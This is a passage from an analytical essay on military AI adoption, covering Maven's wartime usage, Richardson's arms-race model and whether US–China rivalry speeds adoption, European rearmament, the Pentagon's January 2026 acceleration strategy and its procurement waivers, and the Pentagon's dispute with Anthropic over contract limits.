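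A doubling every six months is about 12 per cent a month. Usage within the system grew much faster than that, with one-month increases of 38 and 89 per cent and a 45-fold rise in peak tokens. Some of this growth might have come from new tools for building automated assistants, but a jump this large in the month when staffs had to plan thousands of strikes is hard to explain without the war. The emergency seems to have made people who already had the tool use it much more intensively, but its effect on how many people had it is unclear.

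Much of the military's support for Maven also predates the war in Iran. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to more than $1 billion in May 2025, and the Marine Corps began giving dozens of units access that August. On 9 March 2026, ten days into the bombing, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. According to CSIS's summary of his memo, he justified this by citing the older plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. The war may have sped up the order, but officials had wanted such a system since 2019.

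Without the war, the Pentagon would probably have reached a similar number of accounts at around the same time and signed many of the same contracts. But fewer of its people would have relied on the system under pressure, and it would have had a weaker argument for spending more on it. The Israeli military, by contrast, used so little commercial AI before the war in Gaza that the war more plausibly determined whether it adopted the technology at all in those months, not just how heavily it used it.

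### From targets to budgets

The campaign also showed that Maven did not yet do some tasks well. Striking 13,000 targets uses up munitions, and commanders lacked a good way to plan operations around the stocks that would remain over the next 90 days, according to Stanley's remarks in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. His office has since been adding data on supply chains, budgets, and the readiness and location of forces. He said that Maven had already replaced six to ten older data-analysis systems. In September, he told Harper's publication that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses but not at connecting its logistics data back to purchasing.

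Ding and Dafoe predict this spread from dramatic to routine uses for a general-purpose technology. Horowitz expects the routine uses to meet the least resistance, since better inventory tracking threatens few careers. The war helped this spread by showing that American staffs could pick targets faster than they could work out whether there would be enough bombs for a long campaign. Extra drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had once created a similar imbalance, producing more video than analysts could watch.

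The US Marine Corps has also widened access to Maven. A licence that took effect on 1 October 2026 lets every command, including the reserves, open accounts on any network its staff may use. The previous licence covered only certain commands and one secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines had used the system in one month that summer, equal to about 3 per cent of the roughly 170,000 Marines on active duty. The Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. It was encouraging each command to appoint someone to lead the introduction of the system, but had not yet published its full plan for the rollout.

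## Is there an AI arms race, and does rivalry short of war speed adoption?

Most of the armed forces now buying AI are not fighting a war. China has not fought a major war since 1979, yet its military is trying to obtain language models, as are the armed forces of several European countries that have not been attacked. If danger is speeding up their adoption of AI, it must do so through rivalry and the fear of a future war. Politicians often call this an AI arms race. In a true arms race, each side buys because the other does, so adoption could speed up even in peacetime. But both sides may be buying AI simply because it has become useful, in which case they would buy it even without a rival.

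### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, wrote down the standard model of an arms race in the 1930s. It has one equation for each country:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here x is country A's level of arms, y is country B's, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, the expense and political strain that hold a country back more as its own arsenal grows. The last terms, g and h, are grievances, meaning the hostility or ambition that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons. They can be negative if there is goodwill.

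The arms levels stop changing when both left-hand sides are zero. Solving for that point gives:

$$x^* = \frac{bg + kh}{ab - kl} \qquad\qquad y^* = \frac{ah + lg}{ab - kl}$$

In an invented example, both countries have a fatigue term of 0.4, a reaction strength of 0.2 and a grievance of 10. Each settles at 50 units of arms. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time.

| Change | A's final level | B's final level |
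|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 |
| A's grievance doubles to 20 | 83 | 67 |
| A reacts more strongly (0.3) | 70 | 60 |
| Both react more strongly (0.3) | 100 | 100 |
| Both react as strongly as fatigue restrains them (0.4) | No limit | No limit |

When A's grievance doubles, B also ends up with a third more arms, although B's grievance and reaction haven't changed, because B responds to A's build-up and A then responds to B's. Arms grow without limit when k × l is at least as large as a × b and the grievances are positive. In the last row, two equal countries would each add 10 units every year forever, and with any stronger reaction the yearly additions would keep growing.

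Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, and he did not believe governments had to behave that way. His model closely fitted the spending of the rival European alliances before 1914, but he had only a handful of yearly figures. Later researchers who applied it to American and Soviet spending often found that a country's own previous budget predicted its next one better than its rival's spending did. The same difficulty arises with AI, because two countries can build up at the same time without either reacting much to the other.

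### A rival's strength that nobody can count

In Richardson's model, countries know each other's level of arms. That is roughly true of missiles and battleships, which satellites and spies can count. But AI "escapes easy counting", Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The tests that researchers use to compare models are also imprecise. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example in an interview with Rodriguez. A government that sees a neighbour with three times as many aircraft may decide not to fight. But it has no similar way to tell whether its software for controlling a swarm of drones is better than the neighbour's.

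CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists research spending, manufacturing capacity, business adoption and the number of deployed military systems as possible measures of who is ahead in AI, and warns that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". An official who wants to show that the rival is ahead can usually find a measure that supports the claim.

We can put this uncertainty into Richardson's equations. Suppose each country in the starting example believes the other has twice the arms it really has. Each then reacts to the other's true level with a strength of 0.4 instead of 0.2, as in the last row of the table. Two countries that would have stopped at 50 units now build without limit, only because each overestimates the other's arms.

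A general-purpose technology also makes it hard to separate a rival's military strength from its civilian strength. If B's companies have 50 units' worth of civilian AI and A treats all of it as military, A's reaction adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 to its side of the equation, which has the same effect as doubling A's grievance. A has some reason for this fear, because Ding and Dafoe argue that a strong civilian base is what lets an armed force exploit such a technology. But B cannot calm A by disarming, because that would mean closing its software industry.

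Governments have misjudged a rival's technology before. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American national income in 1944. It adds that, without the project, the Soviet Union could not have used stolen secrets to build its own bomb so quickly. The argument relies on hindsight, because underestimating Germany would have been catastrophic. Assuming the worst can be sensible for a government in that position, even if the assumption turns out to be wrong.

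Companies publish AI papers and sell their models, so each government can test much of what the other country's firms produce. But it cannot see how far the rival's armed forces have reorganised around those models. There may also be models that no company has released. A security executive told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that the real gap between American and Chinese models could therefore be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest.

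### Scharre's case against the term

Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the competition is real but is not an arms race. He says AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank. Much of the advantage from AI may come outside the armed forces, through productivity and health.

He uses the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once. Competition between the countries must cause that growth, and they must have roughly comparable strength and foreign policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, to be normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25 per cent.

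Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and interdependence, but he thinks the case for an arms race fails on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. In an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in October 2025, Scharre rounded an earlier Bloomberg estimate to about 1 per cent and said this was "not even a priority". He pointed to spending on the Joint Strike Fighter as a sign of the Pentagon's real priority.

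He prefers to call the competition a security dilemma. A state can make a rival feel less safe even if neither spends abnormal sums, and the rival's response causes the harm. For instance, Germany's fear of French work on poison gas helped spur it to develop its own chemical weapons. Both sides then used such weapons in the First World War, which increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

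Scharre worries most about competition in speed. If one force lets machines make more of its decisions to act faster, its opponents may feel they have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. He compares this with stock markets, where automated trading has caused sudden crashes, though regulators can halt trading and nobody can halt a war in the same way. He concedes that a competition in speed is like an arms race in the biological sense, where predators and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains.

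In the podcast he called the current contest an "adoption competition". He thinks that leading Chinese companies may be 6 to 12 months behind American ones, but that the US military is at least 5 years behind the best civilian AI, and perhaps 10. A country would therefore gain far more by halving its military's lag than by extending its companies' lead by a few months.

American defence and intelligence agencies got access to general-purpose AI much sooner than Scharre's estimate of 5 to 10 years implies. They were using Claude on classified networks in 2024, within about two years of the launch of ChatGPT. But rebuilding units and developing new doctrine may take more than 5 years.

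### The spending test with newer figures

The best reply to Scharre is that spending can grow very fast while still being a small share of the budget. Wallace's test concerns growth, so a budget line that makes up 1 per cent of the total could easily pass it.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 was the first with a separate line for autonomy and autonomous systems. The line came to $13.4 billion, or about 1.3 per cent of the $1.01 trillion total. Compared with Bloomberg's figure of $5 billion for 2020, that would be growth of about 18 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, which is well into Wallace's range for an arms race. But Bloomberg counted AI research, while most of the 2026 line was for drones, many of which contain little AI. The comparison shows that Scharre's evidence about the share cannot settle the matter, but it is too rough to establish that AI spending grew fast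 enough to count as an arms race.

Wallace himself looked at total military spending, for which the data are better. None of the growth rates in the table are adjusted for inflation, so they make the case for an arms race look somewhat stronger than it is.

| Budget | Yearly growth | Above 10 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| US defence request for 2026 | 13% | Yes |
| President Trump's proposal of $1.5 trillion for 2027 | Nearly 50% | Yes |
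| China's announced defence budget, 2023 to 2025 | 7.2% | No |
| European Union members together, 2015 to 2025 | About 7% | No |

An arms race in Wallace's sense requires abnormal growth on both sides at once, but China's announced spending is growing steadily. Its true spending is probably higher than announced, although if China understates it by the same proportion each year, the growth rate is the same. The proposed American increase is very large, but Congress must approve the money, and much of it would pay for ships, aircraft and missile defence. These figures could support a claim about a general American build-up better than one about an arms race in AI.

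Spending is also a poor measure of how quickly a force adopts general-purpose AI. The companies that build frontier models have already paid for most of the development, using money from investors and civilian customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with several AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million, and gained access to models that had cost far more than that to build. An armed force could put language models into every headquarters for less than the price of a few fighter jets, and Wallace's test would not detect it. Scharre's spending figures support his point about the word "arms" but provide little evidence about whether rivalry is speeding up adoption.

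American leaders talk as if they were racing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the AI strategy he signed in January 2026 that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Lawfare also quotes Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Chinese government's public language is milder. Its 2021 position paper for the United Nations urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Such statements are easy to make, and a government that feels behind has good reason to ask others to slow down.

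### Is China reacting or modernising?

We can tell a reaction from parallel modernisation only when one side does something unexpected and the other then changes course in a way that cheaper or better technology doesn't explain. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 comes closest to such a case. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, claimed that R1 rivalled OpenAI's models and had cost only about $6 million to train, a figure that left out much of the real expense. The news triggered a sell-off that erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*. The article predicted that the surprise could lead the United States to invest more in military AI and start the kind of feedback loop that Richardson's reaction term describes.

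Inside China, R1 mattered mainly as a better tool. The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), was interested in language models before R1 appeared. In 2024 researchers linked to the PLA described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on an openly published model from the American company Meta. R1 was Chinese and, like Meta's model, free to download, so an office could run it on its own closed network. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders published that year had mentioned DeepSeek, while one had mentioned Qwen, a rival Chinese model. The Cipher Brief, citing the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, says DeepSeek has also become part of the PLA's efforts to modernise military healthcare.

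These reports are evidence of demand, and perhaps of access. A tender is a request for bids, so it shows what an office wants to buy, not what its staff use each day. Hospital software is also very different from software for planning an attack, although Horowitz would expect adoption to begin with uses like hospital software. The timing suggests that the supply of models mattered more than fear of attack. Nothing in early 2025 made an attack on China suddenly more likely, but PLA offices had just gained a strong model that they could use without asking a foreign company.

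Over a longer period, Chinese planners have clearly reacted to the United States. After American-led forces destroyed much of Iraq's army in 1991, China rewrote its military strategy in 1993 to prepare for local wars fought with advanced technology. Chinese strategists have since treated AI as the next stage of that change. Rivalry therefore helps to explain why the PLA wants military AI at all, but the arrival of a cheap domestic model better explains when its offices began asking for this kind of AI.

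Scharre's conversations with Chinese officers suggest that China may automate its military more slowly than Americans commonly expect. He told 80,000 Hours that the officers he meets sound sceptical of AI and want people to supervise it from "above the loop", whereas people in Washington often expect an authoritarian state to automate readily because it distrusts its own people. Officers who talk to foreign experts may not be typical, but a party that insists on control from the top has an obvious reason to be wary of machines that act on their own.

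### China in American documents

American officials often cite competition with China when they discuss AI. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and warns that China aims to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. China set that target in a 2017 national plan. Officials who cite the target to justify an American purchase in 2026 may therefore be responding to something they had known about for nine years.

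The timing of the Pentagon's AI purchases in 2025 fits a reaction to the DeepSeek shock, but three other developments would each have encouraged the same purchases. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract in May, signed contracts with AI companies in July and opened a platform with several commercial models to its staff in December. However, Palantir and Anthropic had put Claude on classified networks before DeepSeek released R1, a new administration took office in the month of the release, and American models improved throughout the year. The only response that DeepSeek alone can explain is a defensive one, Congress's ban on the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies using DeepSeek's models.

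Officials also have a motive to mention China whether or not it changed their minds, because citing a foreign threat is the easiest way to win an argument about money. The Cipher Brief complains that the January 2026 strategy arrived "with fanfare" but that the budget did not follow. If fear of China were strongly driving adoption, one would expect funding to rise with the rhetoric. Even so, invoking a rival can affect adoption through rules and priorities, which are easier for a minister to change than a budget. Opponents of a new system have a harder case to make when the secretary of defence has declared that moving slowly is the greater danger. Milner and Solstad describe this mechanism.

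### European rearmament

Europe had a clearer shock in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Members of the European Union spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the figure of a decade earlier, and much of the increase came after the invasion. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House paper (Bego, 2026), reports that a growing share of the spending goes to new technologies, including AI. By some estimates, venture-capital investment in dual-use AI (products with both civilian and military customers) rose by around 80 per cent in the EU between 2024 and 2025. At least five specialist funds for defence technology opened in Europe in 2025, bringing the total to 13.

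Those percentages start from a low base. Investment in defence technology is still about three times higher in the United States than in all the European members of NATO combined, and European start-ups struggle to raise large sums once they have a product. Investors were also putting a lot of money into civilian AI at the time, so some of the 80 per cent would probably have come without Russia's invasion. But the invasion does seem to have changed who was willing to invest. Banks and funds that had avoided weapons for decades, some of which had rules against investing in them, began to buy into defence companies.

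Bego also lists several motives besides fear of Russia. European governments hope AI will make up for a shortage of soldiers, create jobs and win exports. They also want to depend less on foreign suppliers, including American ones. In January 2026, France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French company that builds language models. French forces can run these models on French infrastructure.

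This wish for independence can slow adoption as well as speed it up. A government that trusts its ally can buy the best product available today, but one that worries about losing access may pay more for a less mature domestic product, or wait until a domestic company has something to sell. Bego observes that some countries are accepting these drawbacks. Tension with a supplier can therefore delay adoption even when tension with an enemy may speed it up.

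In March 2025, NATO's communications agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for the command that runs the alliance's operations. NATO said the purchase took only six months from defining the requirement, making it one of the fastest in its history, and that it expected the command to start using the system within 30 days. That is fast compared with ordinary American procurement, though the six months don't include the longer job of getting officers from 32 countries to plan in a new way. The work began around September 2024, two and a half years after Russia's invasion, so danger alone doesn't explain why NATO bought then and not in 2022. By 2024 the product was mature, American commands had been using it for years, and the supplier was keen to sell. As in the earlier cases, the threat seems to have produced quick results only once the technology was ready and a buyer was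 committed.

### Wars as demonstrations

Armed forces at peace can learn from other people's wars. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to wait, the threshold for adopting the tool was an 8 per cent yearly chance of war, assuming the tool had a 50 per cent chance of helping. If an army concludes from a foreign war that the tool has an 80 per cent chance of helping, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. An army that puts its yearly chance of war at 6 per cent would then adopt the tool instead of waiting, even though its own situation has not become more dangerous.

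A foreign war can also show that a tool fails, which should raise the threshold for adopting it. In practice, the available evidence favors success, because suppliers advertise their successes and armed forces film their hits but keep their failures secret. A foreign military staff that wanted to copy the Americans in Iran would have learned that they used AI heavily, but not whether it helped.

Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that wars that are not between great powers speed up the development and spread of military AI. Their main example is Ukraine, where Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last part of their flight. Ukraine's Avengers software was flagging roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024, according to the defence ministry.

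States share these lessons with their existing partners. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a community whose members share battlefield lessons and help each other evade sanctions. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Iranian-designed drones. Russia's experience with these drones in Ukraine helps improve later versions, which Iran has passed to armed groups in Yemen and Lebanon.

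They say that their "close to certain" refers to the direction of the effect, not its size. Their evidence also concerns drones and AI made for one task. A rival can recover a wrecked drone and copy its parts. When a headquarters uses a language model, the useful knowledge is how staff check its answers and which jobs they give it, and outsiders can seldom see that. Foreign wars should therefore spread cheap drones faster than they spread good methods for using general-purpose AI, even if they make ministers everywhere keener to buy it.

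They call the second step, from faster diffusion to a higher risk of war between great powers, "genuinely open". They see three ways it could happen. If AI seems to favour the attacker, each side may fear waiting for the other to strike. Faster systems may leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. And research has found that earlier arms races were most dangerous between established rivals, which the United States and China are.

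However, cheap drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders by making it very hard to gather tanks and troops for an assault unseen. Arms races also do not reliably end in war. Kempkey and colleagues add that much of the current spending may be ordinary modernisation that has little to do with any particular war. They conclude that the rise in risk is plausible but may be modest. These objections do not weaken the first step of the argument, because armies can learn from Ukraine quickly without coming any closer to fighting each other.

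### Does easing tension slow adoption?

If rivalry speeds adoption, easing tensions should slow it. American and Chinese leaders began to ease tensions in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a protocol on AI intended to keep the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. After President Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which use different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

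On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting, planned for Shenzhen later that month, to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of them. He also said that the two countries would go on competing and that nobody should have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

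Military adoption did not visibly slow in these months. Maven passed 100,000 users in September, and the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement of the dialogue. However, officials must have arranged the licence well before the summit, so these events show only that existing programmes continued and are weak evidence about the effect of the thaw.

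Richardson's model suggests that arms levels would respond slowly to an easing of tensions. Suppose that two equal countries have grievances of 20 each, with the other terms as in the starting example, so that both have settled at 100 units of arms. If a successful summit halves both grievances, each country will eventually settle at 50 units, but it will take about three and a half years to get halfway there, to 75. Milner and Solstad's estimates also give no reason to expect a quick response, because they show the effect of a changed balance of power building up over several years.

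AI adoption may be harder to reverse than an arms build-up. Ships and missiles wear out, and a government that feels safer can choose not to replace them. But staff who have learned to plan with a language model have no reason to stop just because relations with China improve, especially if the subscription is cheap and the model saves them time. Better relations would more likely hold back the next expensive step, such as rebuilding units around AI, than undo earlier ones.

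The dialogue also contains no limits on military use. Even limits did not stop modernisation in the Cold War. A 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, but both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. An agreement about AI would be even harder to enforce, because neither side could count what the other had.

Talks could still help by correcting exaggerated estimates. In the example where each country believed its rival had twice as many arms as it really did, accurate information alone would stop an otherwise unlimited build-up at 50 units. A channel for reporting incidents might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the dialogue concerns how companies test advanced models, which each government already knows a fair amount about. Each knows much less about how the other's armed forces use these models, and neither has offered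 to share that information.

Better relations between America and China could even speed adoption in China. American export controls deny Chinese companies the most advanced chips, partly because Washington fears that the chips would help the PLA to modernise. Scharre regards computing power as a clear American advantage and criticised recent moves by the Trump administration to sell such chips to China. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, attended both the Beijing and the Washington summits. If better relations led to larger sales, the PLA might be able to run much more AI, even if it felt less urgency about adopting it.

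## Which rules do governments set aside to adopt AI faster?

Governments rarely need new laws to buy military AI quickly. Most of the powers they use predate language models, and some can be used without an emergency. Each power shortens a different part of the usual process, which runs from setting a requirement to writing doctrine.

| Instrument | Step it shortens | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
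| Urgent-need procedure (US) | Requirement, and sometimes competition and testing | Regional commanders make the request; the defence secretary can waive many rules |
| "Other transaction" agreement (US) | Contract | Pentagon contracting offices with the authority to sign one |
| Waiver of the autonomous-weapons review (US) | Approval before fielding | The deputy defence secretary |
| Defense Production Act (US) | Contract and delivery | The president, and departments acting for him |
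| Military exemption from the EU AI Act | Assurance | Armed forces and their suppliers, without applying for it |

### How the shortcuts work

An American commander who lacks something needed in a current or imminent war can file an urgent request. The Pentagon aims to meet such requests within two years, so staff look for products that already exist. Under a 2002 law, the defence secretary can also set aside many legal requirements for competition and testing if the lack of equipment is causing deaths or endangering a mission. But someone senior has to use these powers. The Marines' urgent request for blast-resistant trucks made little progress until Defence Secretary Robert Gates took it up.

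An "other transaction" agreement is a contract exempt from most normal procurement rules. Congress first allowed these agreements for NASA in 1958. Officials can negotiate terms much as a private company would, and a losing bidder has few grounds for a formal protest. If a company wins a competition to build a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order production without holding a second competition. The Pentagon used prototype agreements for its 2025 contracts with AI companies, although the companies were already selling the models. Because the terms are negotiable, a supplier can also ask for unusual ones, such as limits on what the military may do with its product.

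The weapons-review waiver comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need, but lawyers must still check that the weapon is lawful. Most uses of language models don't require this review. For example, a chatbot that drafts orders isn't a weapon, so it needs no waiver, even if its mistakes could affect whom a commander decides to attack.

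Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. The act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers and, in some cases, direct the supply of scarce materials. These powers suit physical goods such as chips, but it is much less clear whether the government could use them to make an AI company change a model or drop a clause from a contract.

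The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption is permanent because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. It probably saves less time for general-purpose AI than for a purpose-built targeting system, because a company that also sells its model to civilians must still meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product.

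### The January strategy

The most ambitious recent attempt to set aside rules is the AI Acceleration Strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth signed it on 9 January, seven weeks before the bombing of Iran began. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", but justified this by citing a race with adversaries and the speed of commercial AI. The strategy's orders cover most of the steps in the ordinary route.

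| Step | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| Budget | Use a reserve of withheld funds; base future funding mainly on measures of usage and effect on missions |
| Contract | Favour suppliers that can deliver new models quickly; require "any lawful use" terms within 180 days |
| Security authorisation | Get offices to accept one another's clearances quickly |
| Testing | Treat slow testing and certification as a "blocker" to remove |
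| Doctrine | Name an AI lead in every service and major command within 30 days; review the funding of exercises that make no serious use of AI |

A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute, which covers many rules. Federal law requires secure computer systems, for example, but the Pentagon itself wrote many of the detailed steps for authorising software, so the Board can waive those steps. It cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons. Directive 3000.09 is also departmental policy, but it has its own waiver procedure, and Hegseth's wording does not make clear whether the Board could override it.

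Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, is responsible for the Board and also receives monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are moving. He therefore has a strong interest in speed, which is a reason to worry about which rules the Board will waive. But many of the old rules had few defenders. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, criticise much of the Pentagon's approach but think removing such barriers was long overdue.

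The strategy's best-known target is for the military to be able to deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with suppliers to make this possible, and he made it a main criterion for future purchases. A supplier that needs three months to put its newest model on a military network would therefore be at a disadvantage. Kane and Chaudhry describe the target as a requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, but Hegseth's wording is looser and doesn't require any unit to switch models every month.

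Hegseth also ordered program managers to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace. Together with quick updates, this reduces the risk of getting stuck with an outdated model, which is one of the best reasons for waiting.

Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show that the approach works. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) for planning campaigns and managing battles. Others cover simulation, intelligence and office work. Each project has one leader who reports progress every month. Each was due to give its users a first demonstration within six months, but Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed that deadline.

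The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, made it easier for the Pentagon to buy commercial products. But it also ordered the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models and to notify Congress when it waives the autonomous-weapons review. The Barrier Removal Board can't set those duties aside because they are in statute.

### 1.5 million users

In May 2026 Michael said that the number of people in the department using AI had risen from about 80,000 to about 1.5 million in a year (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). Most of them were on GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models to the department's three million military and civilian staff and had more than 1.3 million users by then. If all the platform's users were new to military AI, it accounted for over nine-tenths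 of the increase.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, as GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* confirms. The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, so it cannot have caused the launch, though it may have persuaded some staff to sign up in March or April. The platform is also older than the Barrier Removal Board, so the largest reported jump in access began before the Board could waive anything.

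The Department of Health and Human Services also gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025, under a deal in which Anthropic charged each federal agency $1 for a year, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports. A health department has no foreign rival to match or war to fight, so its decision suggests that capable models, very low prices and suppliers keen to win government customers could produce mass access without any military danger. International competition may still have influenced the decision, because President Trump was promoting AI across the whole government and partly justified this by competition with China.

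The figure of 1.5 million is also weak evidence of how much work has changed. It falls between the first two measures on the adoption ladder, since someone who tried a chatbot once may count as a user. Under the January strategy, AI projects receive money partly based on their usage figures, so managers have a reason to get people to log in even if those people have little use for the tool.

### Anthropic's two limits

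Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" contracts soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company whose model the military relied on most. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho for Congress, lists Anthropic as one of the four companies that signed the Pentagon's AI contracts of July 2025. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model deployed on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

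The Pentagon argued that both limits were unnecessary because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and its own policies already restricted autonomous weapons. It also objected on principle to letting a supplier restrict lawful military operations. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes Michael as saying that people have to trust the military "to do the right thing". He offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing.

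Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also said the law did not yet account for what AI can do for surveillance. For example, the government can buy location records or browsing histories from data brokers, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. The company rejected Michael's written offer because it thought the accompanying legal language would let the military ignore the limits.

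The Pentagon has a strong point about dependence, because a commander can't rely on a tool if the supplier may decide halfway through an operation that the task breaks the supplier's terms. But the claim that existing rules made the contract limits redundant is weak, at least for autonomous weapons. The main restriction is the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite without asking anyone outside the government, whereas changing a limit in a contract would have required the supplier's agreement.

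### From an ultimatum to a ban

In late February officials threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. On 26 February he said the company could not agree "in good conscience".

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media. Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at that moment, a source told Axios (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' data, including records bought from brokers. If that account is right, the disagreement over surveillance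 concerned a use that the Pentagon considered lawful and actually wanted.

Hegseth's post barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but the formal notice was much narrower. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Amodei said the notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and that Microsoft's lawyers concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Some contractors were more cautious. Lockheed Martin said it would look for other suppliers but expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier.

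The Pentagon's own staff had more difficulty. On 6 March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only she could grant exceptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran from Claude to another model.

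The Pentagon turned to OpenAI within hours. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, these two limits alone do not explain why the government banned Anthropic. The exact wording of the limits, the right to enforce them and Anthropic's public criticism may all have mattered.

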